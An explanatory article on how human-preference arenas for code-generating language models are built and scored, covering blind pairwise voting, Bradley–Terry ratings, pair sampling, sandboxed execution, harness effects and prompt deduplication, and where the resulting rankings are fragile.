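# Human-preference arenas for code-generating language models: how they are run and where their rankings are fragile

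## What a coding arena is and what its scores mean

A coding arena is a platform that ranks language models by asking people to compare the programs those models write. A user makes a request, two models answer it with their names hidden, and the user votes for the better program. Each comparison is called a battle. The platform computes a score for every model from thousands of battles and lists the models by score on a leaderboard. The best-known coding arenas come from Arena, a company formerly called LMArena that grew out of the university research group LMSYS.

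### One battle

In December 2024, Arena opened WebDev Arena, a platform for comparing models that build web applications. A user types a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", which Arena's write-up of the project gives as a typical example. The platform picks two models and sends both the request with the same standing instructions. It then runs each model's program in a sandbox, an isolated machine for untrusted code, and shows the two results side by side.

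The user can now play. Suppose the game on the left enforces the rules but looks like a spreadsheet, while the one on the right looks good but lets a rook jump over a pawn. The user has no written criteria for which fault is worse. The user votes, and only then learns which models wrote the games. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for the general-purpose chat platform on which Arena modelled WebDev Arena. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation out of the vote. For the same reason, the Chatbot Arena team filtered out conversations that contained the names of models or companies.

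A voter can choose the left program, the right program, a tie, or "both bad". A tie suits cases like the one in a screenshot in the programmer Simon Willison's *WebDev Arena*, where two models had built tools for reading web-page headers with the same input fields and nearly the same look. "Both bad" means that neither program is acceptable. On WebDev Arena, 26% of votes were ties, including the 18% that were "both bad", so only about 8% were ties between programs the voter could accept. When Arena looked into the failures, it found models importing libraries that did not exist and writing code that would not compile.

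The record of a finished battle contains the prompt, the two models and the vote, but not the voter's reasons. In announcing Code Arena, the successor to WebDev Arena, Arena lists functionality, usability, fidelity to the request and taste among the things voters assess, but a single vote has to cover all of them. Asking voters for a choice is more practical than asking for a grade. As Chiang and colleagues point out, it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale, whereas two people with different ideas of a "7 out of 10" may still agree on which of two programs is better.

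### Why votes, when tests already existed

Researchers scored code-writing models with automated tests for years before anyone built a coding arena. In HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, the model writes one function per problem, and tests compare the function's outputs with known answers for prepared inputs. In SWE-bench, the model tries to fix a reported fault in an existing open-source project. Both are static benchmarks, meaning that the tasks and the scoring method are fixed. They are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them and get much the same result.

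A test can only check behaviour that somebody specified in advance. That is enough for a function that sorts a list. But the chess request leaves open whether the computer should play the other side, whether there should be a clock or an undo button, and what "simple" rules out, so hundreds of quite different programs would be fair answers. A test writer could check that bishops move diagonally, but would need to know where the bishop is on the page and how to move it, and every model lays out its page differently. Much of the software people ask for is hard to test for the same reasons.

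Chiang and colleagues also object that fixed tests seldom ask open-ended questions, so they miss the back-and-forth of real use. The questions also become public and can leak into the training data of later models, which raises scores without raising ability. The same paper sorts evaluations by whether the questions come from a fixed set or a live source, and by whether the answers are marked against a known solution or by preference. Weekly contests on the programming site Codeforces have fresh questions and known solutions, so they address leaks without needing votes. The reason to ask people for their preferences is that some requests have no known solution.

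Arenas also have considerable drawbacks. Every new model needs a new supply of voters, and nobody can rerun past battles. A vote is weak evidence that code is correct, since a user who tries a generated chess game for five moves will probably not notice that castling is broken.

### From votes to a score

A model's win rate is the share of its battles that it won. Arena reported an average win rate of 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then first on WebDev Arena. A win rate depends on the opponents, so a model that mostly meets weak ones will look strong. Most arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which assigns each competitor a number so that the differences between the numbers match the observed results as closely as possible.

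On the scale that Arena uses, if model A's score is D points above model B's, the predicted probability that A wins a battle between them is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The formula is easier to grasp as odds. The odds that A wins are 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to one. Some values:

| Score gap D | Predicted win rate of the higher model |
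|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 33 | 55% |
| 77 | 61% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

When two models' ratings are close, every 10 points of difference adds about 1.4 percentage points to the higher-rated model's expected win rate. Chiang and colleagues write the same relationship with the constant e in place of 10 and no division by 400, so one unit on their scale equals about 174 points on the leaderboard. Both formulas predict the same win rates.

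Because all the models are scored on one scale, the scores can also be used to predict results for pairs that have never been compared. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C in 76% of battles. This assumes that each model has a single strength that holds against every opponent, which can be wrong, for example when a model is excellent at games and poor at forms.

Ties make p harder to interpret. When Arena computed win rates on WebDev Arena, it counted a tie as half a win for each side, and a "both bad" vote usually counts as a tie too. So if 26% of votes are ties, a 55% win rate could mean that 42% of voters, rather than 55%, preferred the model, while 32% preferred its opponent and the rest chose neither.

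News reports often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system that the 400-point scale comes from. An Elo rating changes after every game because a player's skill may change. A released model is supposed to stay the same, so an arena can fit all its votes at once, regardless of their order. Chatbot Arena began with Elo scores and switched to Bradley–Terry because the estimates were statistically better.

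Only the gaps between scores have meaning. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave the gaps, and so every prediction, unchanged. No score marks a threshold above which programs work. Two models that nearly always produce broken pages would end up with equal scores through "both bad" votes against each other, and two nearly perfect models would end up with equal scores through ordinary ties.

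### The main platforms

Chatbot Arena has run since April 2023, and its coding category ranks models on conversations about code. Voters read the code as text, and the platform does not run it. Copilot Arena, an extension to the code editor VS Code, followed in 2024. Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities* explains that programmers using it choose between two unlabelled suggestions as they work. WebDev Arena followed in December 2024 and was Arena's first platform to run the programs and let voters use them. In February 2025, the BigCode research collaboration deployed BigCodeArena, which runs programs in several languages as well as web pages. TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation* (2025) reports that Arena announced Code Arena on 12 November 2025. Models on Code Arena build an application in steps,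 creating and editing files.

Arena says that Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena, with a new leaderboard that started from zero and carried over none of the old votes. *Text Arena (Coding)*, by the research group Epoch AI, instead describes WebDev Arena as now part of Arena's text leaderboard, but Arena is the better authority on its own product. The difference matters to anyone who looks up a model's "Arena coding score", because Code Arena and the text platform's coding category publish separate rankings from separate votes.

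### A recent leaderboard

Code Arena grew from 31 models and 66,698 votes in mid-December 2025 (LMArena, *WebDev Leaderboard*, 2025) to 90 models and 391,241 votes by 19 June 2026 (Arena, 2026). The table below shows the top ten models for front-end web development, which is building the part of an application that users see, in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The scores and votes come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's data by the Chinese technology site ITHome. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the gap between each model's score and the leader's.

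| Rank | Model and setting | Developer | Score | Votes | Predicted win rate against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | Anthropic | 1824 ±16 | 2,042 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | Anthropic | 1819 ±11 | 4,952 | 49% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xHigh) | Anthropic | 1772 ±9 | 6,785 | 43% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1769 ±15 | 2,093 | 42% |
| 5 | GPT 6.2 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 1766 ±15 | 1,913 | 42% |
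| 6 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1765 ±14 | 2,305 | 42% |
| 7 | GPT 6 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 1764 ±8 | 9,391 | 41% |
| 8 | GPT 6.2 Sol (Max) | OpenAI | 1754 ±15 | 2,067 | 40% |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max (xHigh) | Alibaba | 1751 ±16 | 1,797 | 40% |
| 10 | GPT 6.1 Sol (Max) | OpenAI | 1743 ±9 | 6,538 | 39% |

The words in parentheses are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Some entries also differ in the software the model runs in. In July, for example, Arena added a version of GPT 5.6 Sol running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). So each rank applies to a model together with its settings and the software around it.

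The figure after the ± sign gives the confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the votes after allowing for chance in which votes came in. The interval is wide for new models with few votes and narrow for old ones such as Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902), which was in 20th place with 25,449 votes and an interval of ±6. The intervals of the two leaders overlap almost entirely, so their order is nearly a matter of chance. Both are clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose interval ends at 1781, while theirs begin at 1808. The order from third place to ninth is very uncertain, since the interval of every model there overlaps with Sonnet's. The leader had also lost 14 points since the week before. IT之家 gives no cause, and there may be no significant one, given the interval of ±16 and the four new models in the top ten.

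Even real gaps in score correspond to modest differences in win rate. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranked eleven places and 77 points above Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902), which predicts that it would win 61% of their battles. Xiaomi's Mimo V2.6 Flash, 30th with 1638 points, should still win about one battle in four against the leader. That can matter a good deal to someone choosing a model, because Xiaomi's model cost $0.28 per million tokens (word fragments) of output and the leader cost $40.

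These scores can't be compared with scores on another leaderboard. In the same week, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's overall text leaderboard with a score of 1527 and fourth on its front-end leaderboard with 1769. The gap between first and tenth place was also smaller for text, at 26 points compared with 81 for front-end work. One plausible reason is that people find it easier to choose between two working pages than between two texts. Arena had suggested this about WebDev Arena, where 26% of votes were ties, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena.

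The same score can also mean a lower rank later. Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena's June list with 1654 points. By November, that score would have ranked between 23rd and 26th because stronger models had joined.

A model's score depends on what users ask for as well as on which models it competes against. On WebDev Arena, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked among the worst models at making games but did much better in other categories. DeepSeek R1 did well on job boards and noticeably worse on portfolio sites, though both count as website design. The overall ranking combined all categories into one score per model, so Gemini 2.0 Flash would have scored lower if more users had asked for games.

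## Building the platform: where people vote, which models meet and how the code runs

Before the first vote, the people who build a coding arena choose where voters will compare programs, which two models will compete in each battle, and what each model receives along with the user's request. A model's harness is everything the platform puts around it: the standing instructions (the system prompt), the required output format, the tools, and the limits on time and length. Four platforms have made these choices quite differently.

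| Platform | What the models write | What the voter can do | How the voter chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | A few lines in the voter's own file | Read both suggestions in the code editor | Accept the top or bottom one, or keep typing |
| WebDev Arena | A web app in a single file | Use both apps in the browser | Left, right, tie or both bad |
| BigCodeArena | A single-file program in one of ten languages | Run, use and edit both programs | The same four options, plus optional votes on aspects such as correctness |
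| Code Arena | A project of several files, built in steps | Watch the work, use both apps and inspect their files | Vote after opening both previews |

### What voters see and do

When a programmer using the Copilot Arena extension pauses for half a second while writing code, the extension asks two models to continue the code and shows both continuations in grey, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one, pressing Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and either keystroke counts as a vote. Chi, Chen and colleagues (*Copilot Arena*, 2025) took the stacked layout from Git Diff, a tool for comparing two versions of a file.

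Copilot Arena's voters are working on their own tasks, and the code they accept goes into their own projects. But they judge the code by reading it, in a median of seven seconds, and the extension does not run it for them. Arena noted in its early account of the project that they also cannot record a tie. They can ignore both suggestions and keep typing, but that could mean either that both were bad or that they already knew what to write. Users ignore most suggestions. In three months, Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions.

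The layout also affects the votes, since users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The extension decides at random which model goes on top, so this habit does not favour any model, but it hides some of the difference between them. In Arena's early data, users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.7% of the time when it was on top and 23.4% of the time when it was at the bottom. For Gemini Flash, the figures were 85% and 12.8%. If each model is on top half the time, Sonnet's overall acceptance rate is 55% and Gemini Flash's is 49%. Nearly all of that six-point difference comes from battles in which the model was at the bottom.

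On WebDev Arena, where voters use the running programs, every answer must be a single-file app written with React, a popular JavaScript library for building interfaces. Because both models produce the same kind of program, one build process works for every battle. But the range is narrow, and Arena lists other web frameworks, server-side code and multi-file projects among the things WebDev Arena could not test. The system prompt also contains design instructions, such as keeping to a consistent colour palette, and a promise of a $1 million tip for good work. The design instructions may help a model that designs poorly by default more than one that would have chosen a sensible palette anyway.

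Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, set out to cover much more than web pages. Their platform accepts Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, HTML, C, C++, Java, Go, Rust and Markdown. It runs programs in eight environments:

- React and Vue, for web apps
- Core Web, for plain HTML pages
- Streamlit and Gradio, for Python programs with a web interface
- PyGame, for games
- Mermaid, for diagrams
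- an interpreter, for programs that print text or draw a plot

Voters can edit a program and run it again, read its error messages, and ask both models for changes. In one session that Zhuo and colleagues describe, a user asked for an event planner and tested the form by entering a date, a time and a video link. The user then complained that the page looked boring, asked for emojis and brighter colours, and tested the new version with a fuller event description.

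This freedom makes some battles harder to interpret. If the user names no language, one model may answer with a Python app and the other with a React page, and the vote reflects the choice of technology as well as the quality of the code. To check whether this mattered, Zhuo and colleagues recomputed the ranking using only battles in which both programs ran in the same environment. The order was largely the same, with OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini still at the top.

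On Code Arena, the models work as agents, planning a job and carrying it out in steps by calling tools. When the platform opened, these tools included `create_file`, `edit_file` and `read_file`. A voter can watch an app take shape in a live preview, look through its files and ask for changes. According to Arena's help page, the voting buttons appear only after the user has opened both previews. This prevents people from voting after looking at only one app, but a glance at each is enough.

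Arena added multi-file projects to Code Arena in February 2026, and by April it was experimenting with apps that include a server and a database. In July, it made these "fullstack" apps a regular feature and gave the models a command line, web search and a development server that keeps running while they work. A voter can now ask for a shop with customer accounts, place an order, log out, and check that the order is still there after logging back in.

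These additions make the battles more like real software work, but they also make old and new votes harder to compare. Arena declined to carry over WebDev Arena's votes because, it said, combining results from different environments and scoring systems would compromise the data. The same concern applies to Code Arena's votes from before and after July 2026, because the models had different tools. Arena says that it measures how each interface change affects voting and compensates for the effect before updating the leaderboard. This is easier to do for a moved button than for a new database, because the database changes what the models can build.

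### Which models meet

The rule that decides which two models meet in a battle is known as pair sampling. The simplest rule gives every pair the same chance. Its weakness shows when a new model joins, because the new model has no votes while the others may have thousands. BigCodeArena therefore gives each model a weight, normally the same for all, and raises the weight of new models until they have enough votes. If model i has weight w_i, the probability that the platform picks models i and j is

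p(i,j) = w_i · w_j / Σ w_k · w_l

where the sum in the denominator runs over every possible pair, counting each pair once.

Take two established models, A and B, each with a weight of 1, and a new model, N, with a weight of 2:

| Pair | Product of weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| A and N | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2/5 = 40% |
| B and N | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2/5 = 40% |

With equal weights, each pair would have a 33% chance of being selected, and each model would take part in 67% of battles. The double weight raises N's share of battles to 80% and lowers the shares of A and B to 60%. N's share doesn't double because a model can't meet itself and N has only two possible opponents. In an arena with 90 models, the number Code Arena had in June 2026, a double weight would nearly double a model's share, from 2.2% to 4.3%.

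If two new models each have double weight, the product of their weights is 4, so they meet four times as often as two established models do. Each new model's early results then depend heavily on matches against another model whose strength is still unclear, which matters when the platform turns votes into scores.

Copilot Arena had to consider speed as well. Someone who is typing won't wait long for a suggestion, and Chi and colleagues found that the longer a pair of suggestions took to arrive, the less likely users were to accept either one. The wait depends on the slower of the two models. The team used past response times to estimate the wait for each pair, and then chose pairs with the probability

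p(i,j) = exp(θ_ij / τ) / Σ exp(θ_kl / τ)

Here θ_ij is a number for each pair, which an optimisation procedure adjusts to shorten the average wait. That goal alone would put the fastest pair in every battle. The temperature, τ, prevents this by evening out the probabilities. If three pairs had θ values of 10, 5 and 0, the first would appear in over 99% of battles at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, the three pairs would appear in 51%, 31% and 19% of battles.

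Chi and colleagues set the temperature between 5 and 10. This cut the median wait to 1.07 seconds, from 1.61 seconds when every pair had the same chance of being chosen. Every model still received at least 2,000 votes, but slow models appear less often, so their scores are less certain.

### Hiding which model was faster

Choosing faster pairs shortens the wait, but one model will still usually finish before the other. A voter who sees one program first may start to like it before the other arrives. Copilot Arena therefore holds back the faster suggestion until the slower one is ready. BigCodeArena shows nothing until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Otherwise, a model could gain votes because its libraries installed quickly.

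Code Arena shows apps while the models are still building them, so voters can see which model finishes first. Making voters open both previews doesn't hide this. But an agent may work for several minutes, and few volunteers would watch a blank screen for that long. Arena stores the response time with each vote, so it could check whether faster models win more often than the quality of their apps explains.

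Users also care about speed. Someone choosing a model for an editor might well prefer a slightly worse suggestion that arrives in half the time, and a leaderboard that hides speed can't help with that choice. Hiding speed makes sense if the aim is to compare the code alone, as long as the platform publishes response times separately. Arena published them in its early account of Copilot Arena and found that people did not necessarily prefer the faster models, which is roughly what one would expect when both suggestions appear together.

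A time limit can also make speed affect the result. SWE-Agent-Arena, a platform for battles between complete command-line coding agents, stops any session after ten minutes, so an agent gets no credit for a better program that it would have finished later.

### Getting chat models to complete code

Copilot Arena also had trouble getting usable suggestions from chat models. A suggestion in an editor often has to fit between existing pieces of code. DeepSeek Coder and Codestral learned this task, known as filling in the middle, during training, and Copilot Arena used their interfaces for it. Chat models such as GPT-4o learn mainly to write text from beginning to end. When Chi and colleagues asked them for just the missing piece, the results were essentially unusable, and most errors were in the format. In one test, GPT-4o mini's suggestion left the line `balance = balance += op`, which isn't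 valid Python.

The solution was to let the chat models write a more natural stretch of code and then trim it. The instructions ask the model to begin by repeating some of the code before the gap and to end by repeating some of the code after it. Suppose that the file contains `total =`, then a gap, then `return total / n`. The model might write:

```
total = sum(scores)
n = len(scores)
return total / n
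```

The extension deletes the parts of the suggestion that are already in the file. That leaves `sum(scores)` and `n = len(scores)`, which fit the gap.

Chi and colleagues tested the method on 1,640 short programs with missing sections. They used nine models and four layouts for the surrounding code, and measured how often the completed programs passed their tests. The method raised the pass rate in 33 of the 36 combinations. With one layout, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 56% to 73%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 7% to 49%. All three exceptions involved Google's Gemini models. In the worst, Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass rate fell from 56% to 26% with a layout that marked the gap with a placeholder.

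A Copilot Arena score for a chat model therefore partly reflects how well this method suits the model. Llama 3.1 70B would have looked very weak without it, even though it was capable of writing the code. The comparison also mixes chat models that use the method with specialised models that don't need it. To see whether this affected the ranking, the team ran DeepSeek Coder through the chat method instead of its own interface, and its performance relative to the other models stayed about the same. This is reassuring, but the team checked only one model.

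### Running the programs

Suggestions in an editor are just text until the programmer runs the file. The other three platforms have to run the models' code themselves, and nobody has reviewed it. It could contain an endless loop, delete files or try to read another program's data. WebDev Arena and BigCodeArena both run programs in sandboxes from the company E2B. According to Arena, each sandbox is a small virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own processor time, memory and network resources. If a program crashes its sandbox, the opponent's program is unaffected.

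BigCodeArena runs the code in each model's answer and shows the voter the result. The platform extracts the code and identifies its language from the label on the code block. It reads the import statements to see which libraries the program needs, and installs any that are missing. To save time, the sandbox already contains 101 of the most popular Python packages. For a web app, the platform puts the code into a prepared project, builds it and displays the resulting page. For a program that runs in the interpreter, it displays the printed text, plots or error message. Time and memory limits stop programs that would otherwise run forever, and each run gets a fresh sandbox so that one battle can't affect the next.

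On WebDev Arena, the model itself had to list the extra libraries and the command for installing them. A model might leave out a library, though, and a platform that reads import statements instead might install the wrong package, since a Python package and the module imported from it can have different names.

An E2B sandbox starts in about 150 milliseconds, although installing libraries and building the app take longer. *How Arena Collaborated with E2B to Build LLM Web Development Evals* (Tizkova, 2025), a customer story on E2B's own site, reports that WebDev Arena's users had started over 230,000 sandboxes by early February 2025. The platform had run just over 50,000 comparisons by then, so each comparison used more than four sandboxes on average. Running these sandboxes is one reason an arena that runs code costs more than one that only displays it.

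Sandboxes reduce the risks but don't remove them, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful code. Code Arena's fullstack apps are harder to isolate because users can supply an API key, which is a password that lets a program use an outside service such as a payment system. An app that relies on such a service needs internet access, so the platform can't simply block its connection.

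Platforms also record what happens in the sandbox. BigCodeArena logs timestamped clicks, key presses, scrolling and changes in window size, so that researchers can replay what a voter did. Code Arena logs every file that a model creates or edits, saves snapshots of the project, and stores each vote with the model version and the environment. Copilot Arena stores less, because its users write private code and can opt out of having it stored. For users who opt out, it keeps only details such as the file type, the length of the suggestions and the response times, so nobody can check later whether the suggestion they chose was correct.

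### How much the harness matters

WebDev Arena provides the clearest evidence that a harness can change an arena's scores. Its models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, with labelled fields for the code, a commentary on the plan, the title, the extra libraries and the command for installing them. The fixed format let the platform process every answer in the same way and detect refusals and errors automatically. Some models could not produce this format reliably, so the platform let them answer in their usual way and used a second model, which Arena calls GPT-4-mini, to convert their answers into the required fields.

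Arena then entered several models, including o3-mini, o1 and some of Google's Gemini models, both with and without the required format. Every one of them scored higher without it, by between 12.98 and 88.76 points, and a Gemini model gained the most. (Arena also describes o3-mini-high's gain of 16.08 points as the smallest, which conflicts with the lower figure of 12.98.) By the formula for Arena's scores, a 13-point difference means that the version without the format would win 52% of its battles against the version with it, and an 89-point difference means that it would win 62%. For comparison, the top ten models on Code Arena in November 2026 were within 81 points of each other.

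The choice of format can change the ranking because the format lowered some models' scores more than others. If o3-mini-high and the Gemini model had equal scores without the format, the Gemini model would be 73 points behind with it and would win only 40% of their battles.

Arena does not explain the mechanism, but there are two likely causes. Line breaks and quotation marks in code must be escaped inside a JSON field, and one mistake can make the whole answer invalid. The instructions also conflicted, because the system prompt allowed only React code, starting with the imports, while the format also required a commentary and a list of libraries.

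The second model makes the result harder to interpret. Answers without the format still had to reach the sandbox with the right libraries, presumably through the converter. If so, the experiment compared a model working alone with a model working with a converter. The converter might have fixed small mistakes or introduced new ones, so the score would partly reflect a model that isn't listed on the leaderboard.

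Studies of coding agents have reached less uniform results. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. They also reran the same combinations unchanged, which earlier studies had not done. An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Changing the harness altered the results on about as many tasks as a plain rerun did, and no harness was best for most models. There were some large exceptions, though. OpenCode, an open-source harness, was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

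*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and similarly found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points. The amount of text the models processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness in September 2026 and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even where success rates were similar.

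By contrast, *How good is your harness?* concludes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. These findings may be compatible, because Liu and Han compared three harnesses that programmers already use for real work, whereas a public benchmark may also attract experimental ones that perform worse. Both studies found that some harnesses work better with particular models.

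That last finding matters most for rankings, because it means that changing the harness can change which model comes first. *Harness-Bench* (2026) gives an example from 26 tasks that involve images or other media as well as text. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 60.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.0. In OpenAI's harness, Codex, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 70.5. With so few tasks, Kimi K3's three-point lead in Claude Code could easily be chance, but its 33-point drop in Codex is less likely to be.

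A milder example appears on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, where GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4% and Claude 5 Fable in Claude Code scored 83.1%. The order reversed when both models used the benchmark's own harness, with Claude 5 Fable at 80.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so neither order is certain.

These studies scored programs with automated tests, so they show how a harness affects whether code works. Arena voters also judge how an app looks, which a harness can affect, for instance through instructions about colours and spacing. Only WebDev Arena's experiment measured the effect on votes, and it tested one format on older models.

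An arena can deal with this by giving every model the same project template and core tools, a common approach described in Design Arena's *Agentic Harness*. No model gets special treatment, but a shared harness can still suit one model better than another. An arena can also let a model run in its own developer's harness, as Arena did when it listed a version of GPT 5.6 Sol running inside Codex. The score then describes the product a customer would use, but it no longer measures the model alone.

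A more ambitious approach is to vary the harness at random. Arena designed its Agent Arena leaderboard so that the platform can pick the model, tools and system prompt independently for each session. The leaderboard uses records of agents at work instead of pairwise votes. With enough sessions, a model's result would reflect its average performance over many harnesses. When Agent Arena opened, though, it varied only the main model. Varying the rest would require far more data, and users would sometimes get a combination that works badly.

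### When a build fails

In WebDev Arena, 18% of votes were "both bad", many of them because programs had missing libraries or would not compile. Another cause Arena found was faulty state management, where an app loses track of changing information. A to-do list with this fault might open normally and then forget every item the user adds. Llama 3.1 was the main source of code with bugs or missing libraries.

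The 18% of votes that were "both bad" include some for apps that ran but did the wrong thing, and leave out battles in which only one program failed, since the voter would normally choose the other. The figure is therefore not the share of programs that failed to run. Battles with one failure may well be more common than battles with two. If each program had a 10% chance of failing, independently of its opponent, both would fail in 1% of battles and exactly one would fail in 18%. Most failures would then appear in the data as ordinary wins and losses, and nobody could identify them from the votes alone.

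Whether a failure should count against the model depends on the cause. If a model imports a library that does not exist, the model is clearly at fault, since the code would fail anywhere. If the package server is down for a minute, the platform or its suppliers are at fault. Many cases are less clear. A model might use a real library that works on most computers but needs a system file that the sandbox lacks, or write correct code for a newer version of React than the template uses. Or the converter might drop a library from the list, so that a correct program fails to start.

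It is reasonable for voters to judge what they see when the platform's rules resemble those of real work and the model knows about them, because a model that can't cope with such rules is less useful than one that can. That argument is much weaker when the model could not have known about the problem. Terminal-Bench's developers ran into the same issue with automated tests. They found that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken, for example because a file or library is missing, and they put most of their effort into separating broken tasks from hard ones.

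Even random platform faults distort scores. Suppose model A is 200 points stronger than model B and would normally win 76% of their battles. If the platform breaks 5% of programs, whichever model wrote them, and voters choose the program that still works when only one does, A's win rate falls to 73%. A still ranks above B, but the measured gap shrinks to about 177 points.

Faults that mostly affect one model are worse, because they can change the models' ranking. If two models are equally good but the platform breaks 10% of one model's programs, that model will win only 45% of their battles and rank about 35 points behind. This could happen to a model that often uses a library the sandbox handles badly.

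Leaving out every battle with a failed build would not solve the problem, because a model's failures would no longer lower its score. If a model produces a broken program 20% of the time, always loses when it does, and wins 60% of its other battles, its true win rate is 48%. Leaving out the failed builds would raise that to 60%, so the model would score better by failing outright than by producing a poor app. Copilot Arena has a small version of this problem. If one model returns nothing, the extension shows only the other suggestion, and the user has nothing to compare it with. SWE-Agent-Arena takes consistently failing agents out of circulation, which saves voters time but also stops the failures from lowering the agents' scores any further.

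The better approach is to find the cause of each failure and exclude only the battles in which the platform was at fault. Agent Arena does something similar when it measures how quickly an agent recovers after a command fails, counting only errors caused by the model and not those caused by the environment. In an arena with votes, the installation and build logs would often be enough to tell the two apart. Rerunning the program in a fresh sandbox would also help, because a temporary fault would probably disappear, while an invented library would fail every time.

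Tools for agents make the question easier to answer. On WebDev Arena, a model wrote its app in one go, without testing it. Since July 2026, models on Code Arena have been able to run commands in the sandbox, so they can try to build the app, read any error messages and fix the code before the voter sees anything. If the app is still broken after that, the model has had a fair chance to catch the fault. The exception is a fault that the model can't fix from inside the sandbox, such as an outside payment service that stops responding while the voter is trying to buy something.

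## Collecting prompts and deciding which ones count

A coding arena's tasks are whatever its visitors type, whereas a static benchmark uses a list of tasks that somebody chose. The arena's ranking therefore depends on who visits, what the page suggests to them and which sessions the operators keep. These factors determine the prompt mix, which is the share of each kind and difficulty of request among the battles that count.

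### Who turns up

Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena gave users free access to leading models instead of paying them. Chi and colleagues advertised Copilot Arena in online open-source communities and offered it in VS Code's extension store. Carnegie Mellon University counted more than 11,200 downloads, over 3,000 users and about 500 users a day. The published ranking used votes from 1,642 people, who cast about seven each.

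Two conditions limited who used Copilot Arena. Users had to switch off any other completion tool, such as GitHub Copilot. The extension also sent the file they were editing to its servers and on to the model providers, whatever their privacy settings. Programmers whose employers forbid sharing code could not use it at work, so the votes probably under-represent commercial software.

Zhuo and colleagues also advertised BigCodeArena in open-source communities. Because collecting votes from the public is slow, they recruited 15 volunteers from the BigCode community as well, and asked them to vary their prompts and complete at least two exchanges with the models in each conversation. Twelve of the 15 had at least three years' experience with Python, but only four reported any with JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of web pages. Web design was nevertheless the platform's largest topic.

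The BigCodeArena paper credits exactly 15 of its co-authors with data annotation, so the volunteers were probably among its authors. Hiding the model names limits favouritism, but people building an evaluation are unlikely to request the same programs as people who just want a program to use.

Arena's own platforms collect prompts from visitors to its website, and the company can change the mix of prompts by changing which votes it counts. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It has counted votes from these battles since May. The battles start mid-conversation and involve longer, harder requests and more coding, so counting them shifted the mix even if visitors were typing the same things as before. Arena doesn't count votes from its side-by-side mode, where users pick the two models by name.

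### Sample prompts and duplicates on WebDev Arena

WebDev Arena's front page offered sample prompts, and Arena found that a large share of the votes came from them. Removing duplicate prompts cut the number of votes by 40%, from 103,096 to 61,473. When Arena recomputed the ranking, the order stayed the same apart from a few minor swaps involving DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. Arena attributed the differences in score mainly to the smaller amount of data.

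This is fairly good evidence that no model ranked high only because of the repeated prompts, since a model that was excellent at the sample tasks and poor at everything else would have dropped in the rankings.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, though, because both rankings include the same 61,473 votes. A model's score on all the votes is roughly a weighted average of its scores on the 60% that Arena kept and the 40% that it removed. If a model scored 50 points higher on the removed votes than on the kept ones, its original score would be about 20 points above its deduplicated score, which might not change its rank. Comparing a ranking from the kept votes with one from the removed votes would be a stricter test.

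The result also does not show that the prompt mix was right. Removing repeats of one chess prompt still leaves the chess prompts that people worded differently. If visitors ask for games far more often than working developers build them, both rankings give games too much weight.

Another weakness of sample prompts is that someone who clicks on one may have no use for the program, while someone who types a request usually knows what they want. A person with no use for the program can still see which app looks better, but is less likely to notice when an app lacks a feature a real user would need.

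Deduplication can also keep some repeats of a prompt. In May 2024, Chatbot Arena's developers capped each very common prompt at 25 occurrences. As LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains, the cap affected about 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings, and removed 8.6% of votes. A cap suits coding prompts better than greetings because a popular request, such as one for a to-do list, is a real task, and 25 votes on it contain more information than one.

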